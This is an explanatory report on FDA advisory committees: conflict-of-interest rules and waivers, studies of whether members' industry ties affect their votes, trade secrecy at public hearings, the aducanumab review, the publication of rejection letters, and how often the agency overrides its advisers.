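Section 208 also counts the interests of a member's spouse, minor children, business partners and employer, and of anyone the member is negotiating a job with. A cardiologist who owns $60,000 of the sponsor's shares has a conflict, and one whose university has a contract to test the tablet may have one too, even if none of the money goes to the cardiologist. A consulting job that ended two years ago is not a conflict under section 208, because the committee's advice cannot change what the company has already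 paid.

A member with a conflict must stay out of the matter unless the FDA grants a waiver. The agency can grant one under section 208(b)(1) if it finds that the interest is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the member's integrity. It can also grant one under section 208(b)(3), which Congress wrote for advisory committees, if it finds that its need for the member outweighs the potential conflict, so it can excuse a large interest if the expert is hard enough to replace. The agency considers the kind of interest, who holds it and how much it is worth, according to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*.

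In 2007 Congress added stricter rules at 21 U.S.C. § 379d-1. Members could not take part if the advice could affect their own or their immediate family's finances, and the FDA could waive this ban only to give the committee "essential expertise". The older text of the statute also capped the rate of waivers at 95 percent of the 2007 rate in fiscal year 2008, falling to 75 percent in 2012. If members with waivers had filled 10 percent of the places at meetings in 2007, the cap would have been 9.5 percent in 2008 and 7.5 percent in 2012.

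Congress repealed the ban, the waiver test and the caps, effective October 2012. Section 208 still applies, but what remains of section 379d-1, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, mostly concerns recruitment and disclosure. At least 15 days before a meeting, the FDA must post on its website the type and size of any interest it has waived, and its reasons. If it learns of the interest less than 30 days before the meeting, it may post as late as the day of the meeting. It must also tell Congress each year how many of the people it approached did not take part because of a conflict.

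These disclosure rules do not cover what the FDA calls appearance issues, which are relationships that section 208 does not forbid but that might lead a reasonable person to doubt a member's impartiality, such as a recent consulting job or a role in a patient group that the sponsor funds. The agency can authorize members with such relationships to take part, and it did so for 27 percent of meetings, according to research that Kanter and Mankowitz cite. It has never posted the authorizations. Members report these relationships in a section of Form 3410 headed "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2 percent of the form and is easy to overlook.

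In February 2024 an FDA panel reviewed TriClip, Abbott's device for leaking heart valves. An official announced that the members had passed their conflict screening, and none had needed a waiver. KFF Health News' *Ten Doctors on FDA Panel Reviewing Abbott Heart Device Had Financial Ties* later used Open Payments, a public federal database of company payments to doctors, to link 10 of the 14 voting members to about $650,000 from Abbott between 2016 and 2022. The money was for consulting fees, travel, meals and research funding. Nothing in the database tied it to TriClip, and most or all of it may have been too old to count in the screening. The panel voted 13–1 that the device's benefits outweighed its risks. The only vote against came from Paul Hauptman, who had the largest total, about $197,000.

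### Whether financial ties change votes

Researchers at Public Citizen, a consumer group that has long criticized industry influence at the FDA, carried out the first large study of these conflicts. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) used the transcripts of all 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict at 73 percent of the meetings, but only 1 percent of members stepped aside. Thirty percent of the disclosed investments were worth more than $25,000, and 19 percent of the consulting arrangements paid more than $10,000.

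The researchers could analyze 76 meetings that included a yes-or-no vote on a specific drug. Excluding everyone with a conflict would not have reversed the majority at any of them. It would have made the margin less favorable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favorable at 8. That comparison is weaker than it looks because many of the votes were unanimous, and removing members from a unanimous vote shrinks the margin even though everyone agreed. For example, if a committee votes 12–0 for a drug and three members have conflicts, excluding them cuts the margin from 12 to 9.

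Comparing members within the same meeting avoids this problem. Members with any conflict were 10 percent more likely to vote for the drug than colleagues without one (95 percent confidence interval, 3 to 17 percent). The effect came from members with ties to a competitor, who were 20 percent more likely to vote for the drug even though it might take sales from the company paying them. Members with ties to the sponsor were estimated to be less likely to vote for it, but that estimate came from only 11 meetings and was far too imprecise to support a conclusion.

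The FDA argued that these results cleared its advisers, because members with ties to a competitor were voting against their own interests. In 2009 Ackerley and colleagues extended the data to 2008 and added committees on devices and biological products. They found no evidence that members voted to benefit the companies they had ties to. Lurie and colleagues had suggested instead that people who work with any drug company may be friendlier to the industry in general. If so, looking only for votes that benefit a member's own company would miss the bias.

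*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) covered 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 drug meetings from 1997 to 2011, which was enough data to separate ties to the sponsor alone from ties to several companies. It reports odds ratios, which compare the odds that members with ties vote for the sponsor with the odds for members without ties. The last column below converts them into percentages for a hypothetical question on which 60 percent of members without ties vote for the sponsor.

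| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Share voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (p = 0.48) | 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 (p = 0.03) | 69% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 (p = 0.005) | 88% |

Pham-Kanter concluded that members tied only to the sponsor were biased, but that those who also worked for its competitors were not. The data support the first finding better than the second. The p-value for members with several ties implies a confidence interval from about 0.77 to 1.75, which includes 1.49, the estimate for members tied only to the sponsor, so the two groups may not differ. The advisory board result is much larger but also imprecise, with an interval from roughly 1.6 to 15.

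None of these studies can show that money changed anyone's mind. A company looks for advisers who already think well of its drugs, and such people would probably vote for them without being paid. Whether money caused the votes may not matter much to the FDA, since a member who predictably favors the sponsor is a poor judge either way. The studies also rely on members' disclosures and cover only people the FDA allowed to take part. If the FDA screened out the people with the worst conflicts, the results are weak evidence of how those people would have voted.

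Lurie and colleagues' finding that no majority would have changed also has a well-known exception. In February 2005, a panel of 32 advisers considered whether Vioxx could return to the market and whether a similar painkiller, Bextra, should stay on it. Ten advisers had ties to the drugs' makers, and they voted 9–1 for each drug, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The panel narrowly backed both drugs, but without those ten advisers it would have voted 12–8 to withdraw Bextra and 14–8 to keep Vioxx off the market. The meeting fell just outside the study's dates, and the FDA had classed it as a general meeting, a type the study excluded. The FDA had Bextra withdrawn that April despite the vote, and Vioxx never returned.

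### Payments after the vote

Form 3410 covers current and past interests. Members must report job negotiations with the sponsor, but not a mere expectation that the sponsor will pay them later. In a 2018 investigation for Science, the journalist Charles Piller looked for such later payments. He searched Open Payments for what 107 physicians received from 2013 to 2016, all of whom had voted on one or more of 28 drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2014.

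Forty of the 107 advisers had received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the makers of drugs they had reviewed or from competitors. Twenty-six had received more than $100,000, and seven had received more than $1 million. Much of the money was research funding that companies paid to universities. Such funding helps a scientist's career but doesn't necessarily add to their income.

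The cardiologist Jonathan Halperin was on the FDA advisory panel that voted 7–1 in July 2010 for AstraZeneca's blood thinner Brilinta. The company later reported nearly $2 million in research funding connected to him. Halperin replied that the money had gone to Duke University for a large trial of Brilinta, and that his own role was to chair the trial's monitoring board. He had thus helped judge the drug for the FDA and was later responsible for watching for its harms in a trial its maker was funding. Halperin denied that any hope of future money had influenced the vote, but agreed that such hopes could bias people.

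Companies pay leading cardiologists whether or not they advise the FDA, so the totals do not show that companies rewarded favorable votes. Detecting a reward would require comparing advisers who voted yes with advisers who voted no, or with equally prominent specialists who never served. The first comparison would be difficult for these drugs because most advisers voted for them.

The investigation has stronger evidence of a gap in ordinary screening. Of the 17 advisers who later received the most money, 11 had disclosed in journal articles that they had support from competitors of the drug's maker around the time of the meeting or in the year before, and five of those also had support from the maker itself. The FDA mentioned none of this publicly and issued no waivers. The advisers may have left the support off their forms, or the agency may have known and decided that it did not count as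 a conflict. Outsiders cannot tell, because the forms are confidential. When Science asked for some of them, the FDA said it could not find two advisers' forms and that releasing a third would invade the adviser's privacy.

Some medical organizations already ask the people who write their treatment guidelines to avoid ties with affected companies for a period afterward. David Kessler, a former FDA commissioner, told Science that banning later payments to advisers would be complicated but was worth discussing. Limiting such a ban to consulting and speaking fees would spare research funding, and Open Payments would reveal most violations by doctors.

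### What strict exclusion would cost

Opponents of strict exclusion argue that the people who know most about a disease usually have industry ties. They say the FDA could replace these experts only with people who know less, and that the weaker advice would do more harm than a little bias.

FDA staff and former members told GAO that the experts the agency wants are the same people companies want for their research. *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007), a study of 16 meetings or panels done for the FDA, found that more experienced members were more likely to have received waivers. But expertise was unrelated to the amount of money involved, and the median interest was only $14,500, according to FDAnews' *Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest May Be Unavoidable*. A cardiologist may learn a great deal from running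 a company's trial but nothing from owning its shares, so the FDA could refuse to waive conflicts from investments with almost no loss of knowledge. Investments made up 30 percent of the members' conflicts that Lurie and colleagues could classify.

The second premise is more doubtful. Conflict rates in Lurie and colleagues' study ranged from 10 percent on the reproductive health committee to 51 percent on the anesthetics committee, and seven of the 16 committees had rates of 20 percent or less. Science found that 34 of 118 advisers took no industry money after serving, though the 118 included 11 federal scientists, who can almost never accept it. *FDA Can Find Unconflicted Advisory Committee Members, Groups Say* (FDAnews, 2007) reported that several public interest groups had reanalyzed the 2007 study and told the FDA it could easily find qualified experts without conflicts. "Easily" may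 be too strong for rare diseases, and a low conflict rate does not prove that the members without ties knew as much as those they replaced.

Excluding a member with a conflict can also leave a committee without the expertise it needs if nobody finds a replacement. In September 2005 a committee reviewed muraglitazar, a diabetes drug with possible heart risks. No cardiologist was present, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict. The committee backed the drug. Weeks later Steven Nissen, who went on to lead the LIGHT trial, and two colleagues reported in *JAMA* that the drug appeared to double the risk of death, heart attack and stroke, and its makers soon abandoned it. The FDA could have avoided the problem by adding a cardiologist without a conflict as a temporary member.

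No study has tested the third premise directly by comparing the quality of advice from the two kinds of panel. If conflicts rarely decide a vote, as Lurie and colleagues found, then tolerating them usually does little damage to the result, and excluding the members who have them would rarely change it. Exclusion would mainly harm the discussion, which the FDA considers a member's most important contribution.

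An expert with a conflict of interest can join the discussion without voting. The 2007 law explicitly allowed waivers of that kind, and the FDA still sometimes lets a member take part this way. Someone who sits on the sponsor's advisory board could explain the trial's results, answer questions and leave the vote to people without such close ties. The expert might still sway the other members, but they would know about those ties if the FDA disclosed them.

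## Public hearings and trade secrets in FDA advisory review

An FDA advisory committee questions a drug company in front of reporters, investors and the company's competitors. The FDA publishes most of the trial results that the committee will debate, but it keeps formulas and manufacturing methods secret so that the hearing doesn't reveal how the company makes its drug.

### One meeting, from notice to transcript

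*Meetings of an advisory committee*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a designated federal employee to call each meeting or approve it in advance, and to approve the agenda, so a committee cannot decide for itself to review a drug. If the FDA wants advice on the heart failure tablet, it publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, at least 15 days before the meeting. The notice gives the date and topic, instructions for requesting a speaking slot, and the reasons for closing any part of the meeting.

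The sponsor and the FDA's reviewers each write a briefing document that presents the trial results and their interpretation. The FDA prefers sponsors to leave out confidential information so that it can publish the whole document. If a sponsor does include any, it marks the passage, and FDA staff decide whether the law allows them to redact it in the public version. Committee members get the documents first, and the FDA aims to post the public versions at least two full business days before the meeting. This gives outside experts little time to check what may be hundreds of pages of analysis.

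At the hearing, the sponsor presents its case and FDA reviewers present theirs. For the tablet, the sponsor would report 200 deaths, compared with 270 on placebo. An FDA statistician might point out that most of the difference came from hospitals in one country, and a committee member could ask the sponsor to explain it.

The open public hearing comes next. FDA rules require one at every meeting, and it lasts at least an hour unless the speakers finish sooner. Patients, relatives, doctors and advocacy groups can each speak for a few minutes. The chair asks them to disclose any financial ties to the sponsor or its competitors, but they may speak even if they decline. Committee members, by contrast, have to pass a financial screening.

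The committee then discusses questions written by the FDA, and the wording can affect how members vote. A member might agree that the tablet reduces deaths and still vote no on whether its benefits outweigh its risks. Members vote electronically at the same time, then explain their votes aloud. They voted one after another until the late 2000s, when the FDA changed the procedure so that early votes would not influence later ones.

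After the meeting, the FDA posts a transcript. *Meeting Procedures*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows any voting member to file a separate report with minority views. The agency has no similar duty to explain its own choices. *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees* (Daval and Kesselheim, 2023) points out that the FDA does not routinely explain why it convened a committee, why it chose the questions it asked or what it did with the advice.

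### What the law treats as secret

The Freedom of Information Act gives anyone the right to request federal records, but its Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that they obtained from outside the government. The FDA defines both terms in 21 C.F.R. § 20.61, which the law firm Finnegan (2022) quotes in its advice to companies.

A trade secret is a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that a company uses to make a product and that results from innovation or substantial effort. It must relate directly to the production process. Confidential commercial information is a broader category that covers valuable business data of a type that companies customarily hold in strict confidence. The method for coating the heart failure tablet so that it dissolves slowly could be a trade secret. The price the sponsor pays for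 the coating material could only be confidential commercial information, because knowing it does not help anyone make the tablet.

For decades, most courts also required evidence that releasing commercial information would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food stamp payments. The court ruled 6–3 that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the assurance is always necessary. Justice Stephen Breyer, in partial dissent, would still have required evidence that release would cause genuine harm.

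The decision made it easier for companies to keep information from people who request it. Public hearings could continue because Exemption 4 permits agencies to withhold information but does not require them to. A separate law, the Trade Secrets Act, forbids federal employees to disclose confidential business information unless the law authorizes them to. FDA regulations provide that authorization for hearings. Under 21 C.F.R. § 314.430, the commissioner may release a summary of selected safety and effectiveness data on an unapproved drug so that a committee can consider it in open session. The same regulation generally keeps manufacturing methods and exact formulas secret even after approval.

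| Information about the tablet | Discussed in open session? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and side effects in each group | Yes | Summary of safety and effectiveness data |
| FDA reviewers' doubts about the trial | Yes | Needed for the committee's discussion |
| Method for coating the tablet | No | Trade secret |
| Price of the coating material | No | Confidential commercial information |
| A patient's medical record | No | Personal privacy |

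### What only members may see

Advisory committee members can see confidential material because most of them are temporary federal employees, so showing it to them does not count as publishing it. If the FDA showed an ordinary record to one member of the public, *Uniform access to records*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, would require it to give everyone else access too. The industry representative, who may work for a competitor, can see trade secrets only if the FDA has appointed them as a special government employee.

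When a committee needs to hear information that the FDA may not release, the presenter gives it in a closed part of the meeting. If the presenter can summarize the information without revealing the secret, *Portions of advisory committee meetings*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires them to give that summary in open session. The FDA may never close an entire meeting. Under *Determination to close portions of advisory committee meetings*, in the same code, the commissioner must approve each closure in writing, with the agreement of the agency's chief counsel. If the chair and the responsible official knowingly let someone into a closed part who has no right to be there, that part becomes open to everyone under the code.

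Advisory committees seldom need to close a meeting about whether to approve a drug, because the disputes are usually about clinical trials. A closed session would be more useful if, for example, the FDA suspected that a step in the confidential manufacturing process was contaminating the tablet.

An advisory committee member who leaks a trade secret faces a fine, up to a year in prison and removal from the job under the Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1905. The federal drug law, at 21 U.S.C. § 331(j), separately prohibits revealing trade secrets obtained through the FDA's work, and a first offense also carries up to a year in prison. These penalties may deter leaks, but they do not compensate the company. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that companies cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act, although they can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing information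 unlawfully.

### The aducanumab briefing document

On 4 November 2020, two days before the advisory committee was due to meet, the FDA posted the briefing document for aducanumab, an antibody Biogen had developed to treat Alzheimer's disease. Biogen and the FDA had combined their cases in it, with labels showing whose position each part presented.

Biogen had run two trials of the same design, with about 1,640 patients in each. It stopped both in March 2019 after an interim analysis suggested they were unlikely to succeed, but later data made one of them look successful. The main measure was how much patients declined over 78 weeks on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning.

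| Trial | Decline on placebo | Decline on high dose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 302 | 1.74 points | 1.35 points | 22% less decline (p = 0.012) |
| Study 301 | 1.56 points | 1.59 points | 2% more decline (p = 0.83) |

The FDA's clinical reviewers found Study 302 very persuasive and thought Study 301 did not seriously undermine it. They suggested that Study 301 had failed partly because too few of its patients had received the full high dose for long enough. In an appendix, the agency's statistician, Tristan Massie, disagreed, arguing that the trials contradicted each other and that the evidence did not show that the drug worked. The document also reported brain swelling on scans in about 35 percent of patients on the high dose and 3 percent of those on placebo.

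A competitor could learn the doses, results and side effects from this document, but not how Biogen grew the cells that produce the antibody or purified the product. The committee could find weaknesses in the evidence without discussing those details in public. Scott Emerson, a biostatistician on the committee, compared relying on the successful trial, Study 302, to firing a shotgun at a barn and then painting a target around the holes. Ten members voted that Study 302 could not serve as the primary evidence of effectiveness, and one was uncertain.

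The FDA normally publishes its reviewers' reports on a new drug only after approving it. Because of the advisory committee meeting, Massie's objections were public seven months before the agency approved aducanumab in June 2021. Doctors and insurers who doubted the drug could cite the agency's own statistician.

The joint format made the disagreement harder to see, though. A reader who skipped the appendix could have concluded that the whole agency supported the drug. A 2022 congressional staff report criticized using a joint document when FDA staff disagreed so strongly among themselves. Separate documents would have avoided that problem without releasing any more of Biogen's information.

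### Who speaks at the public hearing

Speakers at a public hearing can describe things a trial may not measure well, such as which symptoms make it hard to keep a job. But they are not a random sample of patients. People who feel better after taking a drug have more reason to travel to a hearing than people who noticed no difference, and those who died cannot attend. A speaker who improved during a trial also cannot know whether the drug caused the improvement.

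Many speakers have financial ties as well. *FDA and the Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a policy brief from the philanthropic group Arnold Ventures, describes a study of meetings of the FDA's committee on anesthetics and painkillers. About 25 percent of the public speakers had conflicts of interest, and about a fifth of those, or roughly one in 20 of all speakers, did not disclose them. Speakers with conflicts were more likely to support approval. Whether or not money changed their opinions, the committee can learn little from a series of supportive speakers about what patients in general think.

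Companies can also organize support long before a hearing. The FDA twice refused to approve flibanserin, a drug for low sexual desire in women. Its maker, Sprout, then helped fund a campaign called Even the Score, which accused the agency of sexism and encouraged women to speak at FDA meetings. In June 2015 a committee voted 18–6 to recommend approval with safety restrictions, and the FDA approved the drug that August. Sprout had also submitted new studies since the last rejection, so it is unclear how much the campaign influenced the vote.

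Requiring speakers to disclose their ties, as Arnold Ventures recommends, would be an easy improvement. Companies could still pay for a sympathetic patient's travel, but committee members would know about it. A ban on paid travel would be harder to justify, because it would exclude patients who cannot afford the trip.

### Share prices and pressure on members

Biogen's shares rose 44 percent on the day the FDA posted the aducanumab document. They fell 28 percent on the first trading day after the committee's vote, closing below their price before the document appeared. Such swings hurt investors, but they are a weak argument for secrecy because the agency gives everyone the document at the same time, whereas secret reviews would give an advantage to anyone with a contact inside the company or the FDA.

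Committee members know that their comments may change a company's value by billions of dollars, and they often vote only hours after patients have pleaded with them for a drug. Medtech Insight's *US FDA Advisory Committee Formats Can Spur Unhealthy Dynamics* reports that Robert Califf, the FDA commissioner from 2022 to January 2025, worried that giving people a thick book of documents and then gathering them in a room could improperly influence the outcome. The agency was reviewing the whole advisory process at the time.

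Simultaneous voting addresses only part of Califf's concern. It prevents members from copying each other's votes, but they have already listened to each other for most of a day, and a confident speaker may have persuaded the rest. Such persuasion is harmful only if it comes from status or emotion instead of better arguments, and a vote count doesn't show why members were persuaded.

Monitoring boards avoid much of this pressure by deliberating in private, but an advisory committee has no ongoing trial to protect. Closing its discussions would remove members' explanations of their votes from the public record. Those explanations are often more useful than the count, because a member who votes no over a fixable problem gives the agency different advice from one who thinks the drug is useless. The FDA might reduce group pressure and lose less of this information by collecting each member's written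 opinion before the meeting, provided it published the opinions with the transcript.

### Rejection letters since 2025

The FDA used to publish its rejection letters, known as complete response letters, only if it later approved the drug, according to the law firm Skadden's *FDA Pivots on Publishing Complete Response Letters* (2025). For drugs that never reached the market, the public mostly had to rely on the company's own account.

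Pharmaceutical Online's *An Incomplete Response*, a column by the transparency advocate Josh Morrison, describes a 2015 analysis in which FDA researchers compared 61 letters refusing approval with the sponsors' press releases. The releases reflected only 93 of the agency's 687 reasons for refusal, about 14 percent. In 2010, an FDA task force had proposed publishing such letters, but companies objected and the agency did not act.

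In July 2025, the FDA published more than 200 letters from 2020 to 2024. It called this "radical transparency", but *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) found that most of the letters were already available because the agency had since approved the drugs. The larger change came that September, when the FDA released 89 letters about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn, and promised to publish future letters promptly.

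The letters let outsiders check what companies tell investors. PharmaVoice reports that one letter showed that Corcept Therapeutics' description of a rejection differed from the FDA's actual reasons. Some companies have become more open in response. In February 2026, Disc Medicine published its letter when it announced that the FDA had rejected its rare disease drug, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*.

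The FDA redacts these letters much as it redacts briefing documents. PharmaVoice describes one to Ascelia Pharma, about a drug that makes liver tumors easier to see on scans, in which the agency's main criticism is readable. After one group of specialists had found no clear benefit in the scans, Ascelia had a new group reread them, and the FDA thought this might have introduced bias. In a letter to Galderma about a competitor to Botox, the agency blacked out nearly everything except that an inspection had found problems at the factory. Galderma's own announcement was more informative. When a drug fails because of how the company makes it, protecting trade secrets can hide most of the explanation.

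In April 2026, an unnamed drug maker petitioned the FDA through the law firm Covington & Burling, arguing that the agency's policy of publishing letters about unapproved drugs broke confidentiality laws and could cause competitive harm. Fierce Biotech reports that the petition also asked the FDA to let companies comment on redactions before publication. Dickos and Butler (2026), in *CRL Release Update*, note that the FDA had long considered such letters exempt from disclosure and changed its position without the usual request for public comment. The consumer group CSPI (2026) sees fewer legal obstacles. It made 32 recommendations for greater FDA transparency, including releasing these letters. It found none that would certainly require a new statute, though it thought clearer statutes would help with half of them.

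The request to comment on redactions is reasonable, since sponsors can already mark confidential passages in their briefing documents. A short deadline would keep companies from using the process to delay publication.

The FDA's practice has been erratic. It paused publication in April 2026, released 14 letters on 10 July, and then confirmed the pause was over. RAPS reported that the agency planned to propose a rule in October clarifying the commissioner's power to publish. On 12 November, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported another apparent pause. But by 2 December, according to *Watchdog Wednesday* (Hobbs, 2026), the agency had posted two letters it had sent in November to Summit Therapeutics and Capricor Therapeutics. The FDA is publishing at least some letters within weeks, but companies and patients cannot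 yet rely on prompt publication.

Even publishing the letters promptly would not replace a hearing. A letter gives only the agency's side, and only after the decision, and nobody can question the people who wrote it. At a hearing, the sponsor can answer the FDA's doubts while the application is still open, and outside experts can judge the answer. The letters are most useful for drugs that a committee has already discussed. Daval and Kesselheim note that the FDA does not respond to a committee's recommendations when it rejects a drug, but readers can compare the transcript with the letter to see which of the members' concerns the agency shared.

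## How often the FDA overrules or bypasses its advisers

The FDA overrides its advisers when it approves a drug that a committee voted against, and bypasses them when it decides without convening a committee. Overrides get more attention because critics can point to the vote, but bypasses became far more common between 2010 and 2021.

### Two counts of disagreement

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) compared committee votes with FDA decisions from 2008 to 2015, covering 376 meetings on drugs, devices and other products. Of these, 271 concerned new products, 78 concerned new uses for existing products, and 27 concerned safety measures such as a stronger warning or a withdrawal. The FDA went against the vote in 83 cases, or 22 percent. It was stricter than its advisers in 62 and more lenient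 in 21.

*When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports that most of the stricter decisions, 48 in all, were refusals to approve new products. The FDA later approved 29 of those products. In 12 of the 21 more lenient decisions, the FDA had not adopted a safety measure within a year, although a committee had wanted it. Only eight were approvals of new products that a committee had voted against.

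*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021, but not meetings on devices or vaccines. By November 2022, the FDA had acted in line with 262 of the 298 votes that could be compared with a decision, or 88 percent. It had approved 142 of the 147 new drugs that committees supported and 20 of the 60 they voted against.

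The two studies seem to disagree about whether the FDA or its advisers are more cautious, mainly because they followed the votes for different lengths of time. Zhang and colleagues limited their follow-up to a year, while Daval and colleagues followed the earliest votes for almost 13 years. Suppose a committee backs the heart failure tablet, but the FDA asks for another trial and approves the tablet two years later. Zhang and colleagues would count this as a disagreement, and Daval and colleagues would count it as an agreement. If the committee had voted against the tablet, these classifications would be reversed.

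Daval and colleagues also give figures for one year after each vote, which makes a fairer comparison possible for new products.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Daval and colleagues, after one year | Daval and colleagues, by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee in favor, FDA did not approve | 48 | 22 of 149 | 5 of 147 |
| Committee against, FDA approved | 8 | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |
| Agreement | 79% of 271 | 86% of 215 | 88% of 207 |

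The last column leaves out eight votes that a later vote on the same drug replaced. After one year, the FDA was the stricter side in 22 of 30 disagreements, so both studies found that the FDA was usually stricter than its advisers when they disagreed. A third count, by the consulting firm 3D Communications, which coaches companies for these meetings, found the same pattern. It compared votes with the FDA's first decision after 133 meetings from 2017 to 2022 and found 86 percent agreement, with 12 refusals after a favorable vote and six approvals after an unfavorable one, according to Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions*.

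Safety votes account for some of the remaining gap. Zhang and colleagues found disagreement in 13 of 27 safety votes, while Daval and colleagues found it in only 3 of 26. Changing a drug's label can take more than a year, which may explain part of that difference, but both samples are small.

The studies also had to reduce a day of discussion to a yes or a no. Where a committee voted on several questions about a drug, Daval and colleagues counted one favorable answer as support. Zhang and colleagues chose a single question per meeting, and Zhang told Brennan that this missed any hesitation members expressed about their votes. Such choices can change how a drug is classified. Daval, Ameet Sarpatwari and Aaron Kesselheim published an earlier study in *Health Affairs* in 2022 that listed ten new drugs approved despite a negative vote. The list, given in Craven (2022), *FDA's use of adcomms prior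 to drug approval decreased*, includes flibanserin, the drug for low sexual desire, although the committee's last vote before approval was favorable. Their 2023 study counts that vote as positive.

An approval after a negative vote is not always an override. Among drugs that eventually won approval, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one, which is long enough for a company to produce new evidence. Committees advised the FDA to wait for further trial results on the cancer drugs olaparib and selinexor and on a new use of pembrolizumab, another cancer drug. The FDA waited for the pembrolizumab results but approved olaparib and selinexor without waiting. Only the olaparib and selinexor decisions clearly went against the advice, but all three count as disagreements.

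The FDA could settle such cases by asking the committee again, but it rarely does. Daval and colleagues found only eight repeat votes on the same question in 12 years. Six of them turned a negative recommendation into a positive one, and the FDA approved all eight drugs.

### Why agreement does not measure influence

The FDA's decisions matched 88 percent of the committee votes in the 2023 study. Committees supported 147 of the 207 drugs, so an agency that ignored them and approved every new drug would have matched 71 percent. Votes clearly help to predict what the FDA will do, but they would also do so if the agency and its advisers independently interpreted the evidence the same way.

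The FDA's review division, the staff handling an application, usually decides whether advisers see it, according to Relias Media's *More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees*. Because the FDA selects the cases, the rate at which it agrees with its advisers may not show how much their advice influences it. A division that sent only close calls to a committee might disagree with it often, even if the advice often changed the division's mind. Agreement would be high if the division instead sent cases it had already decided, seeking public backing, though the advice would have changed nothing.

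The FDA also writes the questions its advisers answer. Carome (2022), in *Outrage of the Month*, reports that the wording varied widely in the *Health Affairs* study and that some questions did not directly address whether the FDA should approve the drug. A committee might agree both that the heart failure tablet reduces deaths and that a second trial would be useful. The FDA could then approve the tablet or wait, and claim the committee's support for either decision.

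Committee members read the FDA's own analysis before they vote. If a skeptical staff review persuades them to oppose a drug and the FDA then rejects it, their agreement partly reflects the FDA's influence on the vote. Daval and colleagues acknowledge that the FDA may be persuaded by its advisers, that advisers may predict what it was already going to do, or that it may organize meetings to favor the result it wants, but their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

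One year after advisory committee votes, the FDA had followed 85 percent of the positive votes and 88 percent of the negative ones, which shows no lean toward approval. A gap appeared only with longer follow-up, which put the figures at 97 and 67 percent. Genevieve Kanter relied on that gap when she wrote in a commentary, summarized by Craven (2023) in *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says*, that the FDA seemed to be looking for reasons to approve drugs.

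Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA disagreed more often with divided committees. The agency may give more weight to a united panel, or strong evidence may produce both a lopsided vote and an easy decision. To measure a committee's influence, a researcher would need to know what the FDA would have done without the meeting. The closest available evidence is the staff's position in the briefing documents, so the most informative cases are those in which the committee disagreed with the staff.

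### Aducanumab, 2020–2024

With the FDA's own reviewers divided over Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, the committee took four votes on 6 November 2020.

| Question, in brief | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Study 302, taken alone, strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does an earlier, smaller trial support that conclusion? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
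| Considering everything, can Study 302 be the primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The FDA did not ask its advisers about accelerated approval. This route lets the agency approve a drug for a serious disease before the company has shown that it helps patients. The drug must instead affect a surrogate endpoint, such as a scan or blood test result, in a way that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company usually then has to run another trial to confirm the benefit. Aducanumab cleared amyloid plaques, clumps of protein that build up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. In its third question, the FDA came closest to this issue but did not ask whether clearing plaques was likely to slow patients' decline.

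Pink Sheet reports that the FDA had told the committee it was not considering accelerated approval. On 7 June 2021, the agency granted accelerated approval because the drug cleared plaques. Agency officials later told congressional investigators that they had used data from several development programs that were not available when the committee met.

New data can justify changing course, but here they were also a good reason to consult the committee again, and the FDA had seven months to do so. The agency did reconvene the same committee over Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. Members voted against the drug in March 2022, then for it that September after the company submitted new analyses. However, a second meeting does not guarantee a correct answer. Relyvrio failed in a larger trial, and its maker withdrew it in 2024.

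The FDA approved aducanumab after ten of the 11 voting advisers had rejected Study 302, the main evidence that the drug helped patients. Defenders of the decision can correctly say that it did not contradict the wording of the vote, because the agency relied on plaques instead. But the agency still overrode the advisers' view of the clinical evidence. It also bypassed them on whether to approve the drug based on plaques, because it had told them to disregard that route.

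Three committee members resigned. One was Kesselheim, who told *The New York Times* that this might be the FDA's worst approval decision in memory, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021*. Kesselheim also co-wrote the 2022 and 2023 studies by Daval's group. Other researchers can check the studies' counts against public records, but the interpretation comes partly from someone who had resigned in protest.

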